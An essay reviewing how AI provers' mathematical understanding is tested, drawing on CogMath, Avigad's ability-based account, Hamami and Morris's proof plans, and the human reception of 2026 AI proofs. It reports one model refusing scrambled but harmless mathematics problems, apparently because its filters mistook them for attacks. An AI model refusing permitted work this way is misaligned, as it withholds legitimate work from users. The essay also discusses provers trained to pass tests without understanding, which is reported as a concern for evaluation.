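Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) based their test, *CogMath*, on ideas from psychology and presented it at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. They start from the theory that people first comprehend a mathematics problem, then solve it, and then summarise what they did. The test covers several abilities for each of these three stages, nine in all, which they call dimensions. In their worked example, Ali has 21 dollars and Leila gives him half of her 100 dollars, so he ends up with 71.

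| Stage | Dimension | How the problem changes | Passing answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Paraphrasing | New wording, with Jacob and Emily as the characters | 71 |
| Comprehension | Disruption | Shuffled words within each clause | Anything except 71 |
| Comprehension | Missing condition | No amounts of money | Anything except 71 |
| Comprehension | Redundant condition | Ali counts his money twice beforehand | 71 |
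| Solving | Analogical reasoning | The same sum, about comic books | 71 |
| Solving | Numerical transformation | 30 and 120 dollars instead of 21 and 100 | 90 |
| Solving | Knowledge redefinition | "Half" now means one third | About 54.33 |
| Summarisation | Intermediate step | A question about one step of the solution | A correct explanation |
| Summarisation | Backward reasoning | Ali's final 71 dollars given, Leila's 100 hidden | 100 |

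A simple program shuffled the words. GPT-4 wrote the other altered items, judged whether they were suitable, and supplied new answers where the old ones no longer applied. If GPT-4 couldn't produce a suitable item in ten attempts, Liu and colleagues left that dimension out for that problem.

In one study, a model counts as having mastered a problem only if it passes every item made from it. The study tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Gemini-1.5-Flash, DeepSeek-V2.5, Llama3-8B, Llama2-13B and Mixtral-8x7B. The problems came from GSM8K (elementary-school word problems), MATH (high-school competition problems) and MExam (a new collection of 6,353 questions from Chinese exercise books). On MATH, GPT-4 solved 75.8% of the original problems but mastered only 39.3%.

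Liu and colleagues conclude that ordinary scores overestimate the models' real ability by 30 to 40%, although the lay summary of *CogMath* on the conference website says only that abilities "may be overestimated". The figures are percentage points, and several results lie well outside that range. Llama2-13B fell by only 9.8 points on MATH, because it had solved just 10.6% of the problems, while DeepSeek-V2.5 fell by 51.3 points on MExam. According to Liu and colleagues, none of the models had trained on MExam, so memorised test questions can't explain all the falls. They also tested a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, which solved 98.2% of the MATH problems but mastered 44.8%.

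### What a failed item shows

Part of the fall comes from asking more questions. A model with a 95% chance of passing each item would pass all nine on only 63% of problems if its failures were unrelated. Real failures cluster on hard problems, so this calculation exaggerates the effect, but any solver who sometimes slips will score lower when a single slip means failing the whole problem. Liu and colleagues didn't give the nine items to students, so we don't know how many problems a good student would master.

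Some of GPT-4's reference answers were wrong as well. Human annotators checked them on four dimensions and approved 95.2% to 98.6%, depending on the dimension. If the mistakes were independent, about 13% of problems would have at least one wrong reference answer, and a model that answered perfectly would fail them. That isn't nearly enough to explain DeepSeek-R1's 53-point drop, but it is a large error for a test that requires every answer to be correct.

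The results for each dimension are more useful than the total. On MATH, GPT-4 passed 73.7% of the paraphrased items, only about two points below its score on the originals, so it wasn't relying on exact wording. It passed 63.2% of the items with new numbers. This lower score is more worrying and closer to Benny's case, because someone with a general method should be able to use it with other numbers, though the cause could be harder arithmetic.

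The items that most directly test for missing understanding are also the hardest to interpret. On shuffled and incomplete problems, a model passes if it gives any answer except the original one. A model that says Ali has 12 dollars gets the same credit as one that points out that the question has no answer. This probably helps to explain why the two weak Llama models did relatively better than GPT-4 on these items. A shuffled question may also still be readable. The end of Ali's problem becomes "does Ali much How have", which most people could work out. A model that does so and answers 71 fails the item, although it seems to have understood the question.

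Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, score this ability the opposite way, counting a correct solution to a scrambled problem as a success. They scrambled problems from the AIME, a difficult American school competition, in 13 ways, such as reversing words or writing the text in a zigzag, and told each model how to undo the change. GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its accuracy on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters mistook the scrambled text for an attack, in which case the refusals would not be evidence about its mathematical ability.

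Models with public weights did much worse in the same experiment, with average losses of up to 54%. But layout alone made a large difference. Gemini scored 99% on the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth across the page, but 65% on the same problems when it ran up and down the columns. Language models process text in chunks that are often longer than a letter, so breaking up words can make a model fail before it gets to the mathematics.

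*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) uses a better method for scoring questions that have no answer. A separate language model checks whether the response recognises the difficulty, so a random wrong number gets no credit. Golsefid tested o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4-mini on altered versions of 100 grade-school problems. The models reliably detected when essential information was missing, but when a question rested on an impossible premise, all four tended to calculate an answer anyway. This looks like a real gap in understanding, though the models may just have learned to answer mathematics questions with a number.

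None of these experiments included the models behind the proofs of autumn 2026. The results from Golikov and colleagues suggest that CogMath's 2025 figures are a poor guide to stronger models, at least for surface alterations. But high scores can still be fragile, and an ordinary test would not show which ones are. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, which tests whether models can predict what a computer program will do, reports that GPT-5.2 was right on 99.12% of the original items but did markedly worse when the inputs changed, while Gemini 3 Pro held steady.

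Liu and colleagues say their approach could extend to theorem proving. The question about x² + 2y² would make a good test item. Unlike a shuffled sentence, it changes the mathematics, so a wrong answer is much more likely to reveal a mathematical weakness.

### Whose weaknesses?

The main objection to this approach is that the tests were designed around people's weaknesses. Teachers choose questions about decimals to catch the mistakes that children like Benny make. A machine might have none of those weaknesses but have quite different ones. Few people would have thought to test whether a strong mathematician could read down a column as easily as across a page. Zhang and colleagues recognise part of the problem. They point out that computers calculate very fast, never tire and don't share the limits of human working memory, and they leave open whether AI should imitate such limits.

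Cui, Do and Sachan (2026) give the proponents' reply in *Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?* They test whether a model that answers a question correctly can also answer the questions that logically come before it. They think this order comes from mathematics rather than human psychology. If a model can do 3 × 3 but not 3 + 3, they argue, it probably didn't get the first answer by reasoning.

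They compared eight models with about 18,000 students. The students answered 79.6% of their questions correctly, and for 72.7% of those correct answers they had also got every prerequisite question right. The best model, Qwen3-80B, answered 92.5% correctly but had all the prerequisites right for only 48.2% of its correct answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had them all right for 31.1% of its correct answers.

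The gap between the students and the models is smaller than it looks. On average, Qwen3-80B got about the same share of the prerequisites right as the students did, and it fell behind mainly when the measure required all of them. The students may also have had fewer prerequisites to get right, since Cui and colleagues had records only of the questions each student attempted. Another language model labeled the concepts each question involved, and 79.3% of the 400 labels that people checked were correct. However, the gap was about the same on the questions that passed this check.

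The reply is only partly convincing. Some dependencies are part of mathematics itself, since nobody can follow the Gaussian proof without knowing how to multiply. But Cui and colleagues took their order of topics from New York State's school standards, which were written for teaching children, and they admit that a prerequisite can be harder than the question that depends on it. A machine that learned the same topics in another order wouldn't necessarily be confused.

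Erlwanger's interviews offer a better answer to the objection. No test designer had predicted that a child would turn 4/11 into 1.5, as Benny did. Erlwanger discovered Benny's rule by asking him to explain his answer and following up on the explanation. This method doesn't require knowing the mistake in advance, so it could also expose mistakes that no child would make. A language model's account of its own reasoning may be false, but an examiner could check an AI prover's account the way Erlwanger checked Benny's. He gave Benny more fractions and saw that the rule predicted the answers.

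## The view that abilities matter and likeness to people does not

Erlwanger's interviews would have worked just as well on a machine, because nothing in his method depended on Benny being a child. Supporters of the third view want tests like these, and do not think an AI prover needs to learn, make mistakes or think as people do. Avigad offers the fullest theory behind the view.

### Understanding as ability

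A mathematician's knowledge is a stock of definitions, theorems and proofs. For Avigad, understanding is what lets someone use that stock and add to it. Solving a hard problem takes a long sequence of steps, and each step has too many possible moves to try them all. Someone who understands the subject can pick out the promising moves.

Avigad talks about abilities rather than particular procedures because different procedures can achieve the same result. For example, when a claim about whole numbers follows directly from a general theorem of algebra, the ability that matters is recognising the claim as a case of the theorem, by whatever procedure. Abilities also build on one another. Adding 47 and 38 in the usual way requires the ability to add single digits and keep track of place value.

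He treats concepts as bundles of such abilities, and one of his examples is the concept of a group. A group is a collection with a rule for combining any two members to get a member of the same collection. The rule must be associative, so that (ab)c = a(bc). One member, the identity, must change nothing when it combines with another, and every member must have an inverse that combines with it to give the identity. The positive and negative whole numbers and zero form a group under addition. The six symmetries of an equilateral triangle also form a group, made up of three reflections and three rotations, counting the one that leaves the triangle where it is.

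Someone could memorise that definition without understanding groups. If a teacher says that a student understands the group concept, and a colleague asks what that means, Avigad expects the teacher to list things the student can do:

- **State the definition.**
- **Produce and recognise examples.** The student can see that the positive whole numbers alone are not a group under addition, because they have no identity.
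- **Tell kinds of group apart.** The order of combination matters for the triangle's symmetries but not for adding numbers.
- **Apply theorems.** Cauchy's theorem says that if a prime p divides the number of members of a finite group, then some member other than the identity gives the identity when p copies of it combine. Since 2 and 3 both divide 6, the triangle must have a symmetry that undoes itself in two goes (a reflection) and another that takes three (a third of a turn).

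The list has no fixed end, and it would be longer for a professional algebraist than for a student. Avigad thinks this is appropriate because people use the phrase "understands the concept" just as loosely. Understanding the concept of a group comes in degrees, even though the definition of a group is exact.

A theory of understanding can then ignore how a reasoner comes to have the abilities. Avigad leaves that question to cognitive science, computer science and history, and intends his theory to cover students, neural networks and whole communities of mathematicians. He took this approach in his work on Euclid with Edward Dean and John Mumma. Euclid usually justifies a step by citing an axiom or an earlier result, but he sometimes reads a fact off the diagram, such as that one angle lies inside another. The three researchers set out which inferences of this kind Euclid's practice allows,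 without explaining how people make them. A psychologist could use their description to study human geometry, and an engineer could use it to train an AI prover.

On this view, research on human learners still helps to identify which abilities matter, but understanding does not require acquiring those abilities the way people do. Avigad discusses one such study, in which Liping Ma interviewed Chinese and American teachers, who solved elementary problems and explained how they would teach them.

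### The plan behind a proof

Avigad describes the state of someone who understands. In *Understanding in Mathematics* (2024), Hamami and Morris describe how a person reaches that state with a proof. They hold that a person understands a proof once they have rationally reconstructed the plan behind it, and they consider their account compatible with Avigad's.

Hamami and Morris take their idea of a plan from the philosopher Michael Bratman. Someone who intends to build a house has to form more specific intentions, such as to dig the foundations. In a proof, every intention is to establish one statement from others. They call it an intention "to infer" if a single deduction will do, and an intention "to show" if it needs breaking down. The plan forms a tree with the theorem at the top.

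The Gaussian proof about sums of two squares has a small tree. The conjugate α* of a Gaussian integer α is α with i replaced by −i, and the norm of α is N(α) = αα*.

**Show** that if x and y are each a sum of two squares, then so is xy.

1. **Show** that the sums of two squares are exactly the norms of Gaussian integers.
   - **Infer** that (a + bi)(a − bi) = a² + b², by multiplying out.
   - **Infer** that every norm is a sum of two squares, and the reverse.
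2. **Show** that N(αβ) = N(α)N(β).
   - **Infer** that (αβ)* = α*β*, because swapping i and −i keeps any correct calculation correct.
   - **Infer** the result by rearranging αβ · α*β* as αα* · ββ*.
3. **Infer** that if x = N(α) and y = N(β), then xy = N(αβ), which is a sum of two squares.

The reader recovers this tree from the written proof in what Hamami and Morris call the tracking part of understanding. There is also a rationality part, in which the reader works out for themselves why each intention should split as it does.

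For the Gaussian proof, that reasoning might go as follows. The theorem is about multiplication, and products are easier to multiply than sums, so it would help to write a² + b² as a product. With a square root of −1, it factors as (a + bi)(a − bi), which is a reason to try step 1. Now xy = αα*ββ*, and the aim is to write this as a single number times its conjugate. Regrouping gives (αβ)(α*β*). This has the right form if α*β* is the conjugate of αβ, which is a reason to try step 2.

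Checking a proof requires none of this. A checker takes the inferences in order and considers only whether each is valid, whereas a planner may think of the last line first. Hamami and Morris also allow for partial understanding. They would measure it by the share of the tree a reader has reconstructed, perhaps giving more weight to the harder decisions. A failure to understand can therefore be traced to the parts of the tree that the reader has not reconstructed.

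Their main example is James McKay's 1959 proof of Cauchy's theorem, which is easy to check and hard to understand. For a group with n members, McKay considers every list of p members whose product, in order, is the identity. There are nᵖ⁻¹ such lists, because the first p − 1 entries can be anything and they determine the last. Moving the first entry of a list to the end gives another list of the same kind. Since p is prime, repeating this move produces p different lists, unless all the entries are equal, in which case it produces only one. The lists with equal entries correspond to the solutions of xᵖ = 1. If there are r of these, and s families of p lists each, then

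r + sp = nᵖ⁻¹.

Since p divides n, it must also divide r. The identity is always one solution, so there must be others.

A reader could verify all this and still not know why anyone would think of counting lists. Hamami and Morris place that failure at the top of the tree, where the goal of proving the theorem becomes the goal of counting one set in two ways. They find the missing reason in McKay's introduction, which starts with p = 2. In a group's multiplication table, the identity appears exactly once in each row. If ab is the identity then so is ba, so the identities off the diagonal come in pairs. If the number of rows is even, the number of identities on the diagonal must also be even, and those mark the solutions of x² = 1. The triangle's table has six rows, with two identities off the diagonal and four on it. McKay's lists extend the same idea from pairs to longer strings.

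### What an examiner would ask

An examiner who followed Avigad would set an AI prover a wide range of tasks. In 2008 he listed eleven abilities that people commonly associate with understanding a proof, and Hamami and Morris sorted them by whether they concern the plan, checking or general proficiency. Six of them could become questions about the Gaussian proof:

| Ability | Question | Good answer | Heading in Hamami and Morris |
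|---|---|---|---|
| Give an overview | What is the strategy? | Turn sums of two squares into norms, which multiply | Plan |
| Motivate a step | Why bring in i? | It lets a² + b² factorise | Plan |
| Say where an assumption matters | Where does it matter that there are two squares? | In the factorisation | Plan |
| Answer a sceptic | Why does (αβ)* equal α*β*? | Swapping i and −i keeps calculations correct | Checking |
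| Generalise | Does the theorem hold for x² + 2y²? | Yes, using a square root of −2 | Checking |
| Calculate what the theorem promises | Write 5 × 29 as a sum of two squares | 8² + 9², or 12² + 1² | Proficiency |

Generalising fits oddly under checking, because a reader could check every line of the Gaussian proof without seeing that it extends to x² + 2y². An examiner would do better to treat the question as a test of the plan.

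On the plan-based account, the examiner would ask the prover to lay out the tree for a proof and give a reason for each split. A Lean proof may already show part of the tree, because its tactics resemble the planning steps that Hamami and Morris describe. But the code doesn't record why the prover chose a tactic, and a one-word proof by `ring` has almost no tree. To guard against reasons invented afterwards, the examiner could change the theorem and see whether the stated reasons lead the prover to a workable new plan.

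A prover need not have planned a proof to understand it. Hamami and Morris presume that language models don't plan their proofs, but think people can still understand those proofs by treating them as if somebody had planned them. They also allow that a person may find a proof by luck and that others may later understand it better than its author. By the same reasoning, an AI prover could find a proof by trial and error and come to understand it later.

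An AI prover's plan doesn't have to be one a person would choose. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) reports that AI proofs are more likely to differ from human ones as the propositions become more complex. They also tend to use explicit sequences of operations where a person might cite a higher-level result. This difference isn't a flaw in itself. It would matter if the prover couldn't use the higher-level result when the explicit route became too long, but a preference for one style doesn't show whether it could.

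On this view, an examiner would drop many of the tests psychologists use on people. Psychologists time how quickly people judge which of two numbers is larger, and record how long infants look at a display. These measurements help explain how human brains handle number, which Avigad leaves to cognitive science. An examiner might use a prover's response times as a clue to its method, but wouldn't give it credit for matching the human pattern. The examiner also wouldn't require the prover to learn topics in the order schools teach them or to have an "aha" moment.

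### Whether a list can settle the matter

A prover might pick up these abilities one at a time. Its developers could train it on thousands of overviews and then on thousands of explanations of key steps, until it could answer every question in the table, even if its answers had little connection to one another. A longer list of abilities wouldn't prevent this, because developers could train the prover on those too.

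Avigad can rightly answer that no list of abilities settles whether a student understands either, and that a teacher just decides whether the student can do enough for the purpose at hand. But a teacher can usually assume that a student with several of these abilities has most of the others, and nobody has established this for AI provers. The plan-based account suggests a better answer. If one plan lies behind the abilities, a prover's answers should be consistent with each other, and an examiner can test whether they are. For example, a prover that identifies the factorisation of a² + b² as the key step should also identify it as the step that fails for three squares. A prover that had learned each kind of answer separately would probably contradict itself on unfamiliar theorems. Consistent answers across many new theorems would be strong evidence of understanding, though no finite number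 of them would prove it.

Another difficulty is that Avigad says his proposal is closer to an account of mental representations than to one of outward behaviour, though he doesn't think representations can be separated from the processes that act on them. This seems to put him nearer to Dr Decode than to Dr Benchmark.

But the internal description he wants is abstract. It would cover what information a reasoner has available, what the reasoner can do with it, and which abilities draw on which others. He compares reasoning to assembling a machine at a worktable, with more parts on nearby shelves and the rest in a warehouse. People have working memory and long-term memory, computers have fast registers and slow disks, and a proof assistant has a few facts ready for the current goal and a large library behind them. The same description fits all three, although they are physically quite different.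 So a prover might have to resemble a person in how its reasoning is organised, though it doesn't need the same materials or upbringing. That is a real concession, because two provers could give the same answers on every test so far and still be organised differently.

The epistemologist Sullivan objects to a related step, from the widely accepted view that understanding involves abilities to the claim that it is a kind of know-how. Sullivan argues that this step rests on an equivocation. Avigad's evidence, that people explain "she understands groups" by listing what she can do, is open to a similar doubt, because those abilities may only be evidence of understanding. People also explain "she has a fever" by citing a thermometer reading, which is only evidence of the fever.

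Looking inside the prover wouldn't be enough on its own, however. In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) consider the idea that a network understands something if it has an internal model of that thing's state and how the state changes, like the Othello board that researchers recovered from a language model. In a proof, the states would be the statements and the changes would be the deductions, so a network with such a model could verify the proof. They argue that the network could still lack several of the abilities on Avigad's 2008 list.

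They use Don Zagier's one-sentence proof that every prime p that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 is a sum of two squares. Zagier considers the triples of positive whole numbers (x, y, z) with x² + 4yz = p. A complicated rule pairs off all the triples except one, so the number of triples is odd. Swapping y and z also pairs off triples, and since the total is odd, at least one triple stays unchanged. In that triple y = z, so p = x² + (2y)². For p = 13 the triples are (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1), and the last one gives 13 = 3² + 2². Many mathematicians can verify the proof easily but struggle to understand it. A record of its valid steps doesn't explain why anyone would choose that set of triples.

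Gupta and Pruthi also borrow an example from Douglas Hofstadter, who imagined a computer made of falling dominoes that tests whether a number is prime. When the input is 641, a certain domino never falls. Someone could trace every domino and report that its neighbours never fell either, but the useful explanation is that 641 is prime. Gupta and Pruthi accept that one could add "641 is prime" to the model as another state, but they think this would make the theory of world models harder to refute. They don't deny that AI could understand mathematics. If someone wanted to start with a prover's internals, Avigad could use these examples to reply that researchers need some idea of which abilities matter before they can tell which internal structures are relevant.

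### Symbols and neural networks

None of this would matter if neural networks couldn't have these abilities. Some cognitive scientists used to think that networks couldn't, because they believed that mathematical thought consists of manipulating symbols by rules. Lampinen (2026) argues in *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* that they were wrong about people as well as networks.

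Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made the classic opposing case. They argued that human thought is systematic, meaning that a person who understands one sentence will understand another with the same structure if they know its words. They explained this by supposing that the mind builds representations out of parts, as a formal language does. If so, a neural network could account for higher thought only by implementing a symbol system.

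Lampinen replies that people are much less systematic than this. Adults who have just learned something new may follow the systematic pattern only 70 to 90% of the time. In one of Lampinen's early studies, people who had worked through examples of simple groups did little better than chance on formal questions about groups of that kind. Professional mathematicians also publish mistakes. Lampinen thinks people find patterns easily but learn formal reasoning only with effort. Written symbols let them break a hard inference into a series of easy ones, and with practice they can do some of this in their heads. Intuition guides the search for a proof, and a network can acquire intuition from experience.

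Avigad has moved in a similar direction. Two decades ago he concentrated on symbolic methods and conceded that this might "miss the conceptual forest for the syntactic trees". He now thinks machine learning offers a view of the concepts.

Results from AI offer suggestive evidence for Lampinen's argument. In 2024, Google DeepMind's system reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It used a language model to guide a search for proofs in Lean, and people had to formalise the problems for it. A year later, a system that reasoned entirely in ordinary language reached the gold-medal standard. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropping Lean, because language models also improved in other ways during that year.

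A stronger case is the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when one polynomial map can be undone by another and had been open for almost 90 years. A general-purpose language model found a counterexample short enough to fit in a tweet. Lampinen reports that the mathematician Terence Tao called the counterexample "highly unlikely to be located by brute force". The model may have written equations or run programs along the way, but mathematicians do too, and Lampinen doesn't think this makes either of them a symbol system. The counterexample is good evidence that a network can search well, but much weaker evidence of the other abilities on Avigad's list, such as explaining why a step was natural.

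Lampinen's argument is also in slight tension with the third view. It removes one reason to doubt that networks could have the abilities that matter, but it does so by comparing them with people, who on Lampinen's account are also fallible pattern-finders. If the comparison holds, some findings about how people learn mathematics may apply to AI provers.

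## The view that the test is what people come to understand

Another way to judge an AI prover is by what its readers learn. On this view, the purpose of mathematics is human understanding, so a proof that nobody learns from is unfinished at best, even if every step is correct.

Supporters of this view usually start from *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, a 1994 essay by the geometer William Thurston. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had proposed that mathematicians clearly label speculative results to distinguish them from rigorous ones. According to Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, Thurston replied that mathematicians produce human understanding, and that the reliability of mathematics doesn't come mainly from formal checking. Thurston measured success by "whether what we do enables people to understand and think more clearly", a line that Tao (2026) quotes in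 *Mathematics in the age of AI*. Because the essay is three decades older than the current AI provers, Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, can fairly deny that the emphasis on understanding is a "consolation prize for humans".

### Theorems and ideas

The mathematician David Bessis gives an example from his own career in *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026). His Theorem 0.5 took only a few pages to prove once he had the right definitions. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding concepts that made it easy to state. He later used one of the definitions to solve a well-known problem. That theorem permanently raised his standing in the profession, but he still thinks the definitions were the better mathematics.

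People have often had to develop new concepts to prove a hard theorem, so a proof has been a reasonable sign that they had done so. But an AI prover could prove such a theorem with a very long chain of existing techniques. Mathematicians would then know that the theorem was true but have no new idea to use elsewhere.

*Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) takes the extreme position that a perfectly sound AI proof has no value unless it stimulates mathematicians as other mathematicians do. This is hard to accept, since volunteers could derive Robin's inequality from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis without following that proof. Idrissi has a more moderate view. If an AI settled a question that had bothered him for years, he would be glad to know the answer, but he wouldn't consider the work done until he understood why it was true.

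### Proofs that people can share

De Toffoli and Duede base their case on the fact that a proof gives its reader reasons to believe a theorem without relying on anybody's word. Mathematicians often trust results from outside their own field, but in principle any of them can check the argument themselves, which requires the proof to be intelligible. For most of history, anyone who proved a new theorem also had to grasp the ideas that made it true. Those ideas grew out of existing mathematics, and other people could learn and extend them.

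However, anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the checks on the Riemann proof, so not having to take other people's word for a proof can't be what separates human proofs from machine proofs. De Toffoli and Duede's argument is strongest when it rests on the ideas in a proof, which the Lean code doesn't give its readers.

Some human proofs are also too big for anyone to take in. Tanswell and Berg, in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, discuss the requirement that a proof be surveyable, meaning that a rational agent can grasp and verify it as a whole. The classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can survey, yet mathematicians broadly accept it. De Toffoli and Duede could answer that experts understand the parts of the classification and can explain them to each other. But then a proof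 only has to be intelligible to a community, and the Riemann proof might become intelligible too, as different people work out different parts.

In 1979, the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made a related argument about communities. They argued that people become confident in a theorem through a social process of reading, doubting, simplifying, teaching and using it, and concluded that formal verification could never give people the same confidence in computer programs. The Riemann proof counts against part of their argument, because mathematicians became confident in it within a day, before anyone had read it through. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist who works on mathematics with AI, thinks the social process has moved, so that people now have to decide beforehand what the formal statement should be and work out afterwards why it is true.

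Fukui's own experience suggests that formal checking can also help people understand. A reviewer advised him to formalise his long paper about magic squares. Doing so forced him to state one claim separately, and he saw that he had never proved it.

*The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) defends the social view in light of the recent AI proofs. It accepts that verification in Lean gives people grounds for belief, but argues that a machine proof becomes mathematics only after people extract the argument, criticise it, cut the excess and connect it with what they already understand.

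### Two different complaints

Critics of AI proofs often confuse the claim that the machine doesn't understand the mathematics with the claim that we don't understand the machine's proof. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying of the Riemann hypothesis that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Buzzard was talking about people, who might not know why it is true even if Claude understood the proof perfectly.

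The reverse can happen too. A prover that had only memorised the Gaussian proof about sums of two squares could print it out, and a student could learn a great deal from reading it.

The two claims need different evidence. An examiner has to question a prover or look inside it to find out whether it understands a theorem, but has to question readers to find out whether people understand the prover's work. De Toffoli and Duede's argument is mainly about the readers, so someone could accept all of it and still think Claude understood what it proved.

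### Rewarding digestion

Tao considers what mathematicians should reward if AI becomes good at research. He starts with the goal of solving as many open problems as possible, but finds he has to keep adding to it. The solutions should also be correct, and people should be able to follow them. Other mathematicians then need to absorb the ideas and use them in their own work. Eventually the results should become part of the standard theory of their subject, with "the right proof" replacing the first one.

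Until recently these goals went together, so mathematicians could reward whoever solved a problem first and expect the rest to follow. Tao warns that AI could separate them. He cites Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. If AI produces proofs faster than people can check, explain and absorb them, the number of solved problems will become an increasingly poor measure of the health of mathematics. Tao therefore wants the profession to put less emphasis on being first and more on exposition, refereeing and other work that helps people digest proofs.

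He also proposes, as a rule of thumb, that authors shouldn't publish a result unless they can show that they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it, and that people should regard a proof nobody can explain as incomplete even if a computer has verified it. By that rule, the Riemann proof was still incomplete when Alpöge released it, since he had not yet mastered large parts of it. But the rule tests the human authors, so a prover's work could fail because they hadn't studied it.

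According to *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026), part of digesting an AI's proof is finding out which of its ideas are already in the literature, because the AI's text may not credit them. The paper proposes sharing undigested solutions with researchers who want to work on them, who would then publish only what they have managed to digest.

AI could also do some of this work, but people might understand the mathematics less well as a result. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that writing mathematics is partly how people come to understand it, since they clarify definitions and notice new questions as they write. A mathematician who receives a finished explanation misses that part of the process.

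Prestige can also affect which machine proofs people try to understand. Ananyo Bhattacharya, writing in the *Spectator*, argues that once a machine has reached a result by brute force, people have less incentive to look for a more illuminating proof. The Riemann hypothesis is so famous that many people started work on its proof at once, but less famous results may not get the same attention. Tao reports that a database of problems posed by Paul Erdős already holds dozens of AI-generated proofs, including a substantial number that no expert has volunteered to vouch for.

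### What readers have made of three AI proofs

In early 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's Aristotle produced a Lean proof that settled Erdős Problem 728. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that Sothanaphan then translated the code into an ordinary mathematical argument. So a proof that starts out as code can become one that people can read.

A larger example came in August 2026, three months before the full Riemann proof. An Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), Claude instead proved that more than 66% of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line. The hypothesis is that all of them do. The previous record was about 42%. Claude generated over 600 initial ideas, and the mathematics it wrote came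 to about 31 million tokens (short pieces of text).

Mathematicians read the argument and condensed it, and reviewers looked for gaps. Anthropic says two of its mathematicians, Alpöge and Ralph Furman, studied the work to understand the new results and how they related to earlier ones. An independent proof by a different method later reached the same figures. *The Industrialization of Noise* describes an improvement of this kind, from 40% to 60%, as "an impressive feat of computational engineering". That description undersells the improvement, because the percentage comes from a theorem about the zeros as a whole, not from checking them one at a time.

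The Riemann proof itself is much harder to digest, but people have worked out its general shape. Bartosz Naskręcki's online atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, divides it into three parts:

1. **A bound on the primes.** The proof establishes an upper bound for certain weighted sums over the primes.
2. **No zeros on the right.** A zero to the right of the critical line would be incompatible with that bound, so there can't be one.
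3. **No zeros on the left.** A known symmetry of the zeta function pairs any nontrivial zero on the left with one on the right, so there are none there either.

The atlas describes the last two parts as well understood. Nearly all the difficulty is in the bound. For a sum over primes up to x, the bound uses chains of about √x "theta lifts" (a construction from the theory of automorphic forms).

By early December there were several attempts at a readable version. McBurnett lists a 45-page outline that followed Rubinstein's longer guide, and a 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola. Claude drafted Adriazola's account under his direction, and it identifies the steps it takes on trust. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December for a talk on the proof. The next day, *The Riemann Hypothesis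 for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation of the hypothesis but, like Rubinstein's guide, left a key bound unproved. So mathematicians could explain why a suitable bound would imply the hypothesis, but these accounts didn't fully explain why the bound holds.

It is too early to conclude that the proof has no ideas people can use, because Holtz's paper appeared twelve days after Alpöge's release. After Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, other mathematicians had to write long accounts checking and filling in his arguments before the community accepted it. McBurnett reports that within ten days the company Axiom had extended the Riemann method to whole families of number systems, although the result still depends on three published theorems. The method was evidently usable before anyone had fully explained it.

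These cases also show a weakness in using digestion to test AI provers. How quickly people digest a proof depends on how well the prover explained it, but also on the proof's length, its fame and how many experts have time to work on it.

### Scoring proofs for their readers

In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the quality of AI proofs directly. Their benchmark, ProofRank, contains 382 difficult high-school competition problems with known answers. They tested 13 leading models and two weak ones on five measures. They compared two models on a problem only if both had solved it correctly, because a wrong proof can look simple and elegant.

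| Measure | How it works | Highest-rated model |
|---|---|---|
| Conciseness | Another model shortens the proof as far as it can without changing the argument | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
| Computational ease | A model judges which proof needs less heavy calculation | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
| Cognitive simplicity | A model judges which proof is easier to follow | GPT-5.4 |
| Diversity | A model sorts up to four correct solutions by technique | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
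| Adaptivity | The prover has to use a technique that the examiner chooses | GPT-5.6-Sol |

The conciseness score is the number of words in the original proof divided by the number in the shortened one. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged about 3.5, so more than two thirds of its text was unnecessary to the argument. GPT-5.6-Sol was the most accurate model, solving 93.4% of the problems, but accuracy had a rank correlation of only 0.2 to 0.4 with most of the other scores. The exception was adaptivity, at 0.89, which is unsurprising because a model can't succeed at adaptivity without a correct proof.

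These scores are far from what Thurston had in mind, because language models did most of the judging and nobody tested whether a reader had learned anything. The simplicity measure hardly separates the models. The highest-rated of the 13 leading models would beat the lowest only about 65% of the time, and Qwen3-8B, which solved only 8.1% of the problems, came second overall. Petrov and colleagues call their measures proxies and don't claim that a higher score is always better. An expert may want a terse proof where a student needs more detail. Adaptivity is the only one of the five measures where more is clearly better, and it may be the most useful for studying understanding, because it requires a prover to do more than repeat its usual method.

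The First Proof project comes closer by using human readers. In its second batch, mathematicians contributed ten research problems whose solutions had never appeared online. Experts refereed the answers of four AI systems for correctness and exposition. Tao reports that for seven of the problems, the referees considered at least one solution essentially flawless or in need of only minor revision.

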